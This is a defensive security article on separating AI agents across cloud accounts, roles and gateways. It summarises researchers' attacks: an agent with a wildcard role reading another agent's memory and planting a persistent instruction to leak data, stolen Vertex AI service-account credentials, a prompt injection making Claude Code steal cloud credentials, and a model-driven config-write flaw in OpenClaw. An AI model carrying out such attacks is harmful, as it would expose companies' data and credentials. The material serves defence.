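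In Mitigant's simulation, a single request to the victim's memory store returned its conversation history, including working credentials, revenue figures and identity-verification data. This confirmed that an attacker needs only the permission and the store's identifier. The simulation creates the victim as well as the attacker, so the contents of the store aren't evidence of what real companies keep in agent memory.

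The attacking agent then added an instruction to the victim's memory to leak data in future replies. AgentCore periodically turns stored conversations into structured memory records, and it did so with the planted instruction, which therefore persisted into later sessions. Ending the compromised session or correcting the attacker's role would not remove the instruction, so a company that finds a wildcard role also has to check its agents' memories.

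In the simulation, Mitigant attached the wildcard role to the attacking agent, and the attack doesn't depend on any fault in the victim's role. In our example, the finance team could write a perfect role for its own agent and still lose its data because the support team used the toolkit's default.

### The same problem on Google Cloud

A month before the AgentCore study, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar problem on Vertex AI, where customers can deploy AI agents to a service called Agent Engine. By default, these agents ran under a "service agent", Google's term for an account it manages so that one of its services can act inside the customer's project.

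Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that requested the service account's credentials from a local address on the agent's machine, much as code on AgentCore can obtain its role's credentials. With those credentials, the researchers could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had already shown another way to obtain the same account's credentials: someone allowed to update an agent could hide code in one of its tools, in this case a currency converter. Shparaga and Hasson found that the account could also read all the agents' chat sessions and memories. An employee whose limited rights included updating the support agent could therefore have read the finance agent's conversations.

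The toolkit on AWS gives each agent its own overly broad role. On Google Cloud, agents shared one account per project by default, with a similar result. An attacker who took over one of these agents gained all the access Google had given the service as a whole.

Unit 42 also found that the credentials worked outside the customer's project. The researchers used them to download the container images at the core of the service from Google's private repositories, which ordinary customer accounts could not open. The credentials could also read storage in the tenant project, a separate project that Google manages to run the customer's agent. Files there mentioned another restricted storage bucket, but the researchers were denied access when they tried to open it.

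Google confirmed that the service account cannot alter Google's production images, so an attacker could not have used this route to tamper with other customers' agents. The credentials also had broad scopes, which determine the Google services a token can be used with, including Gmail and Drive. But to read a company's email, the agent would also have needed a permission that Google does not grant by default.

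Google initially told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google mainly recommends that customers replace the default account with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs.

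That recommendation would deal with most of what the researchers found. Moving the finance agent to a separate project would also have helped, since the default account could access storage and conversations in only one project. But however the customer arranged its projects, Google's private repositories would still have been exposed, because Google had given the default account access to them.

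### Why an account boundary stops a wildcard

A call between AWS accounts needs permission from both accounts, and a wildcard is enough on the caller's side. The support agent's call is blocked because the finance account hasn't granted any permission.

AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the same rules for agents. All four paths were possible because the toolkit's role gave the caller permission, which is enough within one account, and nothing on the victim's side denied it. For an agent to call another agent in a different account, the owner of the called agent must attach policies to both its runtime and its endpoint, the address that leads to a particular version of the agent. Each policy must name the exact resource it is attached to. AWS rejects wildcards there, so an owner can't accidentally expose every agent in the account with a single line.

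In June 2026, AWS extended cross-account access to memory, so an agent in one account can now read and write a memory store in another, but only after the store's owner attaches a policy that allows it (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports cross-account access*, 2026). Memory stores in separate accounts therefore remain separate by default, although the finance team could now make a mistake in that policy.

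#### Exceptions inside one account

Some resources are accessible only if their own policies allow it, even to callers in the same account. AWS (2025) lists roles, whose trust policies specify who may assume them, and encryption keys in its Key Management Service. Some other services have similar requirements. A wildcard on the support agent's role therefore wouldn't let the agent assume the finance agent's role or use the finance team's encryption key unless the policy on that role or key allowed it.

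An explicit denial overrides any permission. Even in a shared account, the finance team could attach policies to its runtime and memory store that deny the support agent access. AWS's documentation is unclear about whether listing only the permitted callers would be enough. One passage says that permission on either the caller's side or the runtime's is sufficient, while another says that if a runtime has a policy, the policy must allow the call. The list would keep all other callers out only if the second passage is right, whereas an explicit denial works under both. AWS doesn't list code interpreters among the resources that support such policies, so the finance team couldn't protect its interpreter this way.

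A permissions boundary, another safeguard within an account, limits what a role can do even if its other policies allow more. But AWS says the boundary does not limit access that a resource's policy grants directly to a role session (a role in use, under temporary credentials), unless the boundary explicitly denies that access.

#### Exceptions between accounts

The most common way to weaken an account boundary is probably to grant access too broadly. In AWS, a resource's policy can grant access to a particular role or to an entire outside account. If the finance team names the whole support account, perhaps because it expects to add more callers later, any role in that account with the matching permission can use the resource. That includes a role with wildcard permissions, whose call the boundary was supposed to block.

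The finance account can also let an outsider assume one of its roles. The outsider then receives temporary credentials with all of that role's access in the finance account. AWS treats requests made with those credentials as coming from inside the account, where the role's own permissions are usually enough. If the role has the toolkit's wildcards, all four paths are open again in the finance account.

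These rules apply to callers that identify themselves with AWS credentials. An AgentCore runtime can instead accept OAuth tokens, which an outside identity provider issues to users and programs. AWS requires the policy on such a runtime to admit every principal and relies on the token check to reject unauthorized callers. If the support and finance accounts both accept tokens from the company's single identity provider, the account boundary adds little protection, and security depends on whether the finance runtime checks who the token is for and what it permits.

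Organisation-wide policies can override access grants. A service control policy limits what the principals in an account can do, and a resource control policy limits access to the account's resources. Neither can grant access, so they can only strengthen a boundary.

### The paths against three remedies

The table shows what would happen to each path if the company applied only one remedy. For the separate account, the assumption is that the support agent keeps its wildcard role and the finance account has granted the agent no access.

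| Path | Scoped role for the support agent | Separate execution environment | Separate account for the finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images | Closed, if the role names only the agent's own repository | Open: the registry is outside both machines | Closed |
| Memory | Closed, if the role names only the agent's own store | Open: the memory service is outside both machines | Closed; since June 2026 the owner can choose to open it |
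| Code interpreters | Closed, if the role names only the agent's own interpreter | Open: the interpreter already has its own sandbox | Closed, unless the support agent can assume a role in the finance account |
| Direct invocation | Closed, unless the support agent needs to call the finance agent for its work | Open: the message arrives as an ordinary request | Closed; opening it takes policies on both the runtime and the endpoint |

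AgentCore's default microVMs already provide separate environments. They don't block these paths, because the attacking agent never has to enter the other agent's machine.

### Would better roles have been enough?

Scoped roles alone would have closed all four paths, except where one agent really needs to call the other. This is a serious objection to using separate accounts, because the fault was in a few lines of one policy, and correcting them takes far less work than setting up and running another account. Unit 42 calls a custom role with minimal permissions the most effective mitigation. Torkura puts the same measure first, and AWS gave the same advice. None of them tells customers to move agents into separate accounts, though Torkura recommends grouping agents by sensitivity so that a low-trust agent can't call a high-trust one.

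Scoped roles also limit what the support agent can do with the support team's own data. Separate accounts can't do this, because that data stays in the support agent's account even if the finance agent moves to another. And two agents deployed in a new account with the toolkit's default roles can still read each other's memories. So a company that can make only one of these changes should fix the roles.

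The argument for adding an account depends on how often roles go wrong, and they tend to gain permissions over time. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends reviewing roles every quarter. But a wildcard that somebody adds the day after a review could remain for three months, and in a shared account it would expose the finance agent the whole time.

AWS's own examples suggest that this is easy to get wrong. The sample execution role in its current documentation closes three of the four paths but leaves the image path open, because it uses a wildcard for image access. Further down the same page, AWS advises customers to limit image access to a single repository, but a developer who copies the sample without reading that far will leave the path open.

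Some rough arithmetic shows how the risk grows with the number of agents. Suppose an account holds $n$ agents, one of which is the finance agent, and each of the others has a probability $p$ of having a role broad enough to reach it. If these mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one agent can reach the finance agent is

$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With twenty agents and a 5% chance of a mistake in each role, this comes to about 62%. Now put the finance agent in its own account, and let $q$ be the probability that somebody there wrongly grants access to the whole of the other account. Both mistakes have to happen, so the probability becomes

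$$q\left[1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right].$$

If $q$ is also 5%, the result is about 3%. These inputs are invented, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the company deploys all its agents with the same faulty tool, nearly every role will contain the same wildcard, and the probability in the shared account will be close to 100%. With a separate account, the probability would still be near 5%, because the tool's mistake affects only the callers' side.

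A company could get some of this protection without a new account by attaching explicit denials to everything the finance team owns. This may well take less work for a few resources that don't change, but the denials become harder to maintain as the team adds more. When the finance team creates another memory store in a shared account, the support agent's wildcard covers it immediately, and the store stays exposed until somebody remembers to add a denial. In a separate account, outsiders can't reach the new store unless somebody deliberately grants them access.

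## Deciding which agents to separate and where to draw the line

With only a support agent and a finance agent, it is obvious where to draw the line. A company with six agents, or sixty, needs a procedure:

1. List what each agent reads, reaches and changes, whom it serves and who administers it.
2. Group agents that could safely hold one another's permissions.
3. For each pair of agents in different groups, check whether the platform already enforces a boundary between them.
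4. If it doesn't, choose the weakest container that does.

### Listing what each agent can do

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes in *Zero risk isn't the job* how their team reviews an agent before approving it. The team first asks what untrusted content the agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. It then asks what the agent can do and on whose behalf, how large its blast radius is, and whether anyone could see it misbehave. If the agent takes in nothing untrusted, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero.

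One of Clinton's cases shows why it is useful to record what an agent's permissions allow, not just what it normally does. Anthropic had built an agent to help with incidents in its production systems. It could read logs, post in Slack (the company's chat service) and draft a report. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived, so it messaged another agent that could write code and asked for a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident work. But a list of the first agent's tools would not have shown that it could get code changed. A separate cloud account wouldn't have prevented this, because the request went through Slack. The entry for what an agent can reach therefore has to include shared channels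 and the agents that read them.

Clinton counted internal Slack messages as trusted input. Another company article, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, gives a reason to be more careful. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that told Claude Code to steal cloud credentials, which worked in 24 of 25 tries. Staff then posted the attacker's prompt in Slack, a trusted channel, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read messages there.

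The last two entries are easier to fill in but can change the result. Two agents with identical permissions may serve competing customers. Anyone who can change an agent's code or role can use everything that agent can reach, so an agent that deploys other agents has at least the blast radius of the most powerful one it deploys.

### Grouping agents

Each group of agents is a trust domain, so two agents can share a group if it would be safe for each to have the other's permissions, even if neither ever gets them.

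It isn't enough to check pairs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a useful way to see why. Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

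Meta wrote the rule for single agents, but it extends naturally to a group with no internal boundaries, because an attacker who controls one member can use what the others have. If $F_i$ is the set of properties that agent $i$ has, a group $G$ breaks the rule when

$$\bigcup_{i \in G} F_i = \{A, B, C\}.$$

Suppose one agent summarises public reviews (A), another searches personnel files (B) and a third posts to the company's website (C). Any two of them could share a group under the rule, but if all three did, an instruction hidden in a review could make them publish the personnel files. So the company has to test the group as a whole, by asking whether it could accept the worst outcome if the least trustworthy text any member reads controlled an agent with every member's permissions.

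Passing Meta's rule doesn't settle that question. A finance agent that reads only trusted invoices has just B and C, but it can still pay the wrong supplier by mistake, and Meta says the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges. A group can also pass because a person approves each outgoing action, but that is a weak safeguard if the person approves almost everything. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and became less attentive as they saw more of them.

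Government advice also favours separation but is less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to "separate high-risk agents into distinct domains" but doesn't specify what container a domain should be. In one scenario, close to the support and finance case, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a support agent, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds because the company has segmented its systems poorly. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, so a company with a payment agent already goes beyond that advice.

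### Choosing the weakest container that works

Stronger containers take more work to run and can make agents harder to monitor. When Anthropic put its Claude Cowork agent in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer track what the agent was doing. The procedure is therefore to choose the weakest container that is sufficient. The table lists the choices roughly in order of strength, though what each one covers varies by platform.

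| Container | When it can be enough | What it assumes about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | The agents have the same permissions, and only their working data must stay apart | Sends every request to the right session |
| Scoped role | The agents use a few stable resources, and somebody reviews the roles | Keeps every relevant policy in the account narrow |
| Separate project or workspace | Different teams in one company run the agents, and the platform enforces this boundary | Limits the keys and staff roles that work across projects |
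| Separate account or gateway | The agents belong to different trust domains, but everyone trusts the same operator | Opens few paths between the containers and protects the central administrators' logins |
| Separate machine or administrator | The parties don't trust the same operator, or fear an escape from a shared machine | With separate administrators, each party has to trust only its own |

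Separate sessions and scoped roles stop different attacks, so many pairs of agents need both before you consider separate accounts.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* gives the usual advice of one role per agent and also recommends an organisation-wide policy. The policy stops agents from assuming roles meant for human staff, even if one of those roles is misconfigured. But it identifies agents by a tag on their roles, so it won't stop an agent whose role isn't tagged.

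#### OpenClaw's isolation ladder

OpenClaw has published a ladder for people who host several customers, or tenants, on its software. Even the lowest step gives each tenant a whole gateway, because OpenClaw enforces no boundary between tenants inside one. An experimental tool called Fleet runs each gateway in a "cell", a container with its own stored data, credentials and chat accounts. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes three steps:

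1. Fleet hardens the containers. It removes special system privileges, caps memory and processor use, and gives each cell its own network so that cells can't contact one another directly. Tenants must trust the operator and the host machine.
2. The operator adds a stronger barrier around each cell, such as a microVM. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to break out, but tenants must still trust the operator.
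3. Tenants get separate virtual machines or physical hosts, with separate administration. This is for tenants who are hostile to one another or don't trust the same operator.

The right step depends on whom the tenant fears. A retailer that runs its own agents is both operator and tenant, and the lowest step would contain a hijacked support agent unless the attacker could escape from the container. But if a contractor hosts assistants for two rival law firms, and one firm worries that the contractor's staff might read its files, microVMs won't help, because a host administrator can read the data in every cell.

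Choosing the gateways is easier before the agents go live. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes splitting a running gateway into several by tier. After the split, a bot answered every message twice if its chat token appeared in two places in the new gateway's settings.

#### AWS's trust zones

AWS sorts agents by risk into public, internal operational and privileged zones. The operator lists which zones may communicate, then enforces that list through the network and a policy on each agent. When agents call tools through AgentCore's gateway, further rules can check the caller's trust level on every call. AWS considers relying on the network alone a mistake, because any agent that could reach another's address could then give it instructions.

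The scheme depends on one trusted and careful operator. Within a single account, an administrator with enough rights could undo all of these barriers. AWS recommends automated checks to catch settings that drift, but its ready-made checks cover only general network security practices. The customer has to write any checks that depend on which firewall group belongs to which zone.

A zone can also hold agents that shouldn't trust each other. A finance agent and a personnel agent both count as privileged, but the finance agent shouldn't read sickness records. AWS suggests limiting calls to agents in the same zone or to named coordinators. If the company allows calls throughout the zone, these two agents can call each other. Tiers group agents by how dangerous they are, so the company still has to decide which agents within a tier can trust each other.

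### When a separate account is worth considering

#### Hostile or unrelated tenants

Tenants can share an agent if the system checks every request. In AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, the tool server uses the tenant's identity to obtain credentials that open only that tenant's data. This depends on every component passing along the right tenant, as does filtering a shared document store by label. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* reports that AWS places this filter at the application layer and recommends separate stores, with their own permissions, for stricter isolation. If tenants compete or might attack one another, separate accounts make a mislabelled request less likely to expose a rival's data.

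#### Public input beside high privilege

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions, but anyone can message a public agent as often as they like. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its answers. The 100-attempt figure is the better guide for a support agent. That rate would be tolerable if a successful attack could only produce a badly worded reply, but terrible if it could reach the payment system.

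#### Different regulators

AWS says that isolating private data in a separate account helps a company comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company has less to examine when it needs to prove who can read sickness records, for example, but the separation doesn't make the processing lawful.

#### Permissions that nobody can audit

A quick test is to ask the team what can invoke the payment function and how they know. If the answer takes a week, or depends on someone who has left, the company can't rely on narrow roles to protect the function. A separately named role for each agent is little evidence that its permissions are narrow, as Unit 42 found with the starter toolkit. Moving the payment function to a new account protects it even before anyone has cleaned up the old roles.

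#### When a separate account adds little

An account boundary adds little security when one team runs both agents, the agents have equal privileges and they constantly share state. Suppose one agent saves research to a folder and another writes reports from it. Even if the agents have separate accounts, an attacker who controls the first can pass text to the second, because the second still has to read the files. And since both agents have the same permissions, the attacker gains no new ones by taking over the second. OpenClaw likewise considers one gateway fine for teammates who already trust each other.

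All three conditions matter. A support agent and a refunds agent may belong to the same team, but if only one can move money, their privileges are very different.

### An example with six agents

Suppose the retailer from the opening case now has six agents:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Can reach | Can change | Serves | Administered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Messages from anyone | Order records | Draft replies, which staff check | Customers | Customer service |
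| Returns | Customers' return requests | Order records | Return labels | Customers | Customer service |
| Delivery | Customers' and couriers' messages | Order records | Redelivery to the address on the order | Customers | Customer service |
| Finance | None, if staff have really checked the invoices | Invoices and bank details | Payments | Finance staff | Finance |
| Forecast | None | Payment schedule and ledger | Cash forecasts | Finance staff | Finance |
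| Personnel | Employees' questions | Leave and sickness records | Leave bookings | All employees | Human resources |

The support, returns and delivery agents can form one group because they all read strangers' messages and already use the same order records. If an attacker took over one of them and used the others' permissions, the likely result would be some wasted labels and courier trips. The finance and forecast agents can form a second group, since both read only records that finance staff have checked. The personnel agent stays separate because neither group should see sickness records.

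If nothing separates the agents inside a group, each member can reach all the others. A group of $k$ agents then contains $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs in which one agent can reach another. The pairs are ordered because the support agent reaching the finance agent is a different event from the reverse. For groups of sizes $k_1, \dots, k_m$, the total is

$$N = \sum_{g=1}^{m} k_g(k_g - 1).$$

Six agents in one group form $6 \times 5 = 30$ ordered pairs. Splitting them into groups of three, two and one leaves $6 + 2 + 0 = 8$ pairs within the groups, and putting each agent in its own group leaves none.

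This count is easy to work out and easy to misuse, because every pair counts the same. A better measure takes account of what is at stake. Clinton suggests multiplying scope by severity as a quick estimate of blast radius. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and caps the total weight that a chain of agents can use up. For the retailer, money will do. Let $p_i$ be the yearly probability that someone takes over agent $i$, and $L_j$ the loss if an attacker gets to use agent $j$'s permissions. The expected loss from attacks that spread is then roughly

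$$W = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \; \sum_{\substack{i,j \in G_g \\ i \neq j}} p_i L_j.$$

Suppose the probability is 10% for each of the three customer-facing agents and 1% for the others. The loss is $10,000 for each customer-facing agent, $1 million for finance, $50,000 for forecast and $400,000 for personnel. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the details:

| Grouping | Ordered pairs | Expected yearly loss from spread |
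|---|---|---|
| All six together | 30 | $470,900 |
| Finance alone, the other five together | 20 | $146,100 |
| Three customer-facing agents; finance and forecast; personnel | 8 | $16,500 |
| Support and finance together, the other four alone | 2 | $100,100 |
| All six apart | 0 | $0 |

The grouping with two open pairs is six times as costly as the one with eight, because one of its two pairs lets the most exposed kind of agent reach the payment system. Direction also matters, since the support agent reaching the finance agent accounts for $100,000 of the expected loss and the reverse accounts for only $100.

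Moving just the finance agent out of the shared account leaves 20 of the 30 pairs open but removes about 69% of the expected loss. If the company can manage only one new account this year, that account should go to the finance agent.

Most of the remaining $16,500 in the three-group arrangement comes from the forecast agent, which could reach payments. It doesn't need that access, so a scoped role would remove most of that risk without a fourth account. Separating all six agents would eliminate the loss from spread, but the company would have to run six accounts. Each agent could still misuse its own permissions, which costs an expected $17,500 a year under any of these groupings.

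The weighted sum also misses some risks. Grouping agents by AWS's tiers might put finance with personnel and leave forecast alone. That grouping also has eight open pairs, and its expected loss of $20,000 is only slightly more than that of the company's own choice, but it lets a payment agent read sickness records. An average loss in dollars expresses that problem poorly. The sum also adds up losses one agent at a time, so it leaves out cases where two permissions are harmless separately but harmful together, as with the personnel files and the public website.

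### Separate accounts or precise permissions?

Some security engineers would leave all six agents in one account and focus on checking each action. Their best argument is that an account boundary doesn't limit what an agent does inside it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore argues for deciding permission at each tool call. The system would check whose authority the agent is using and for what task, rather than granting broad permission at the start that covers everything the agent does later.

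Even a check on every call can miss a harmful combination of calls. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company can leak the documents without breaking either rule. Muruaga's system therefore records what the agent has done in the session and refuses combinations the company has prohibited. An account boundary wouldn't catch this leak, because one agent legitimately holds both permissions.

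Muruaga tested the system by assuming that the model was already compromised and inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated attacks, the system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. Another check, which compared each action with the declared task, cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. The checks took well under a millisecond, but they also interfered with legitimate work, and the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. These are strong results against attacks that nobody can rule out, but many companies would notice the drop in usefulness.

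*Agyn* (2026) describes a platform that gives every agent its own cryptographic identity when it starts and lets it reach only the services that a policy explicitly permits. Agents on such a platform can share a deployment with much less risk than agents in an account with many wildcard permissions.

The best argument for separate accounts is that they reduce the number of detailed access rules somebody has to write and maintain. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that deterministic controls "demand exacting policy specifications". AWS argues for separate accounts because a company can restrict access at the account level instead of managing fine-grained access inside one broad account.

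Six agents and twenty tools make 120 combinations to allow or refuse. Suppose the company splits them into the three groups above, with three agents and ten tools in the customer-service account, two agents and six tools in finance, and one agent and four tools in personnel. Only $3 \times 10 + 2 \times 6 + 1 \times 4 = 46$ combinations then fall within a single account. The other 74 are refused unless someone allows them in both accounts involved.

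AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* agrees that managing tool access agent by agent creates "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". To keep permissions precise without that problem, it recommends a central gateway that checks every tool call against one set of policies. Rules kept in one place are easier to review than permissions scattered across dozens of roles. However, a script that uses the agent's role to call a cloud service directly would bypass the gateway.

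Rules also go out of date. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a list of settings that OpenClaw's developers had blocked the model from changing. The software later gained settings that the list didn't cover, so a manipulated model with access to the gateway's controls could change how the gateway ran commands and forwarded credentials. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because the model couldn't have changed new settings until somebody added them to the list. But that kind of list blocks legitimate work every time the software changes, and people under pressure tend to widen it.

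The two approaches also depend on each other more than the argument suggests. Muruaga's proofs assume that an attacker can't cross from one session to another or tamper with the components that enforce the rules. The first assumption is false in a shared account where a broad role can read other agents' memory or plant instructions in it, so some container has to keep the sessions apart. The disagreement is therefore about how many containers a company needs, which depends on how often its permissions change and whether anyone reviews them. One team with a dozen stable tools and a gateway that every call must pass through could reasonably keep most of its agents together. When several teams add tools every week, it is much less likely that every rule will be right when a stranger's message gets through.

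## Building the separation and testing that it holds

The retailer from the last example has decided to split its six agents into three groups: customer service, finance and personnel. It now has to build a container for each group and check that each one keeps the other two out. The steps below use AWS accounts because AWS documents the controls in the most detail. The order is much the same on other platforms.

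### Building an account for each group

#### Create the account

AWS lets a company manage many accounts together as an organisation. One management account governs the others, called member accounts. The retailer should create three member accounts and run no agents in the management account because, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the organisation-wide limits described in the next step have no effect there. These limits are also unavailable if the company set up its organisation only to combine bills.

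The retailer can then sort the accounts into organisational units, which are folders that apply the same limits to every account inside them. AWS's *SRA building blocks* suggests grouping accounts by function, compliance requirements or common controls instead of by the company's reporting structure. For example, finance and personnel may report to the same director, but only finance needs to make payments.

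#### Set limits from outside

An attacker who takes over a role that can edit permissions in the finance account can give that role any permission it lacks, so some limits have to be ones that no one in the account can change. On AWS, service control policies set such limits. They apply to an account's administrators and even to its root user, the login with full control of the account.

Let $I$ be the set of actions that a role's own policy allows, $B$ the set that its permissions boundary allows and $S$ the set that the service control policies allow. The role's own policy can then give it at most

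$$I \cap B \cap S.$$

If the attacker rewrites $I$ to allow everything, the role is still limited to $B \cap S$. An administrator in the finance account could also change $B$, but not $S$.

The first rule should forbid accounts from leaving the organisation, because an account that leaves is no longer subject to any of these limits. AWS is releasing a ready-made policy to some customers that bans both leaving the organisation and closing the account. The retailer could also forbid anyone in the agent accounts from switching off logging. AWS provides settings that require every AgentCore agent to run in an approved private network, which makes the traffic rules below harder to avoid.

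Service control policies have two important gaps. They don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account. They also don't restrict principals from outside the organisation. If the finance team opens a storage bucket to a contractor's account outside the organisation, a service control policy on the finance account won't stop the contractor from accessing it.

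AWS strongly recommends trying a new policy on one or a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation. If a company removes the default allow-everything policy without replacing it, every action in its member accounts fails. If an administrator turns the whole policy type off and on again, AWS detaches every custom policy and restores only the default one. This second mistake is easier to miss because the agents keep working, but without their limits.

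#### Write new roles

Redeploying the agents with the AgentCore starter toolkit's default roles would bring the same wildcards into the new accounts. Each agent needs a role that starts with no permissions and gains access only to named resources. AWS suggests using IAM Access Analyzer to draft the policy from a record of what the agent has done. Somebody still has to review the draft, because the record can include mistakes and leave out rare but necessary jobs, such as a year-end report.

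AWS's sample role is a better starting point than the toolkit's, but it needs other fixes besides its image wildcard. The role can write to the log streams of every AgentCore agent in the account, so a hijacked returns agent could add false entries to the support agent's logs. It also lets an agent request a token for any user ID the agent supplies, without a check against the company's login system. AWS advises customers to explicitly deny that request in production if they can use verified login tokens instead.

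The sample role's trust policy lets any AgentCore resource in the account assume the role. AWS recommends naming the specific agent where possible. This is worth doing in the customer-service account because it holds three agents.

#### Give each group its own secrets and stores

Each account needs its own secret store, memory stores, image registry, model keys and messaging accounts. The secrets themselves must also be new. If the finance team copies its old payment key into a new secret store, the shared account still holds a working copy, so the team should issue a new key and revoke the old one.

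Sharing any of these items can reconnect the groups. Anyone holding a chat bot's token can usually send messages as that bot, so a support agent with the finance bot's token could write to finance staff under a name they trust. If the two agents share a model key, a surge of support messages can use up the finance agent's quota.

Old memories should be checked before they are moved, because they may contain instructions that an attacker planted. The images should be checked too. Torkura recommends keeping secrets and memory-store identifiers out of the images and supplying them when the agent starts.

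#### Restrict outbound traffic

A hijacked agent needs outbound network access to send stolen data anywhere, and it may use the same access to reach another group's public addresses. AWS tells customers to allow only the outbound traffic an agent needs.

An AgentCore agent on a private network has to download its container image, and AWS stores the parts of that image in S3, its storage service. If the retailer opens a route to all of S3, the agent may also be able to upload files to someone else's bucket. AWS therefore provides a policy that allows downloads only from the bucket where its registry keeps image parts.

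Traffic rules control where data goes, but they don't check what it contains. The support agent must be able to reach customers through its chat service, so an attacker could still persuade it to send order records through that service.

#### Keep the logs out of reach

An attacker who controls an agent may try to hide what it did. The retailer should therefore send its logs to a fourth account that runs no agents, where the other three accounts can add entries but not edit them. The retailer has to set this up before the first agent goes live, because nobody can recover entries that AWS never recorded.

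CloudTrail records who called an agent, but not the commands the caller ran in its session. AgentCore sends those commands to a log in the agent's own account. The two records share a request ID, so an investigator can match them, but only if the retailer copies both to the logging account. AWS also recommends flow logs, which record network connections.

### A small build with OpenClaw Fleet

Fleet, the experimental tool on the lowest step of OpenClaw's isolation ladder, automates part of this work on a single server. If the retailer uses it to create one cell for the support agent and another for the finance agent, each cell gets its own stored data, network and access token, according to OpenClaw's *Fleet*. The operator then adds a separate model key and chat account to each cell.

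By default, Fleet limits a cell to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes. It also makes the gateway reachable only from the server, so the operator has to set up a route for anyone connecting from elsewhere. Disk space has no default limit, and the optional one doesn't cover the cell's stored data. Strangers who send the support agent thousands of attachments could fill the disk that the finance agent also uses, unless the operator sets a quota on the server's filesystem.

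The operator can read the cells' data and access tokens, enter the containers and replace the software in them. Fleet's backups also contain login secrets, so a backup file needs as much protection as a password.

Fleet also doesn't provide an outbound firewall. In its default network mode, a cell can connect to anything on the internet. A second mode blocks all outbound traffic, but of the two container programs Fleet supports, it works only with Podman. With Docker, it would also cut off the operator's access to the gateway. Neither mode suits a support agent that needs to reach only its chat service and a hosted model, so the operator has to write firewall rules on the server.

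OpenClaw has also left out several features that a larger company might expect. Cells can't share a chat account or an entry point for messages, Fleet can't manage cells on other servers, and tenants can't use it to administer their own cells. OpenClaw warns customers not to work around these gaps by sharing a gateway or its credentials, which would remove the separation.

Fleet's built-in doctor command audits each cell's network, port, token, resource limits and folder permissions without changing anything. It reports failures in a form that a scheduled job can detect. It doesn't check whether the operator has put the same model key in both cells.

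### Splitting a deployment that is already running

Building new cells is easier than dividing a gateway that people already use. Trilogy AI describes an operator who had 15 agents in one OpenClaw gateway, all with access to the same 14 secrets. A consulting bot could in theory read the key to the operator's personal notes. The operator split the gateway into five, each with its own settings, keys and stored data, and ran into several problems:

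- Each gateway uses three network ports: the one in its settings, and the ones two and three places above it. Gateways on neighbouring ports therefore collide. A gateway on port 19000 also needs 19003, and so does one on 19001. The operator recommends spacing them at least ten apart.
- Chat tokens listed twice made bots answer twice, because a gateway with one bot created a listener for each entry. In the old gateway, the two entries had belonged to different bots.
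- Users lost their approvals. The old gateway had stored the list of people allowed to message each Telegram bot, and the new ones started with empty lists, so everyone had to pair with the bots again.
- GitHub logins weren't among the 14 secrets. GitHub's command-line program keeps its token in the Mac's own password store, so dividing OpenClaw's secrets didn't divide access to code.

The five gateways still shared a machine, a network and a folder of agent files, and they kept their data under one user's home folder. An agent that could run commands outside a sandbox could therefore probably read another gateway's files, even though it no longer received that gateway's keys. The split made it much less likely that an agent would use the wrong key by accident, but it offered weaker protection against an attacker.

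The operator acknowledged the shared network and suggested containers or virtual machines as the next step. Trilogy AI's *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a later build on AWS that gave each user a separate container, storage volume and set of secrets.

### What often stays shared

A company can create separate accounts and still leave something that connects them. These are the items to look for:

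| Shared item | How it reconnects the groups | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pipeline | Anyone who controls it can replace the code of every agent it deploys | Give each account its own deployment role, and have the group's owner approve changes |
| Administrator login | One stolen login can change the policies in every account | Use a separate administrator role for each account, and never run an agent under a person's login |
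| API key | A copied key works from either side | Issue new keys and revoke the old ones |
| Image registry | Readers can see another agent's code, and writers can change it | Give each group its own registry |
| Memory store | One agent can leave instructions that another will read | Use separate stores, and check old memories before moving them |
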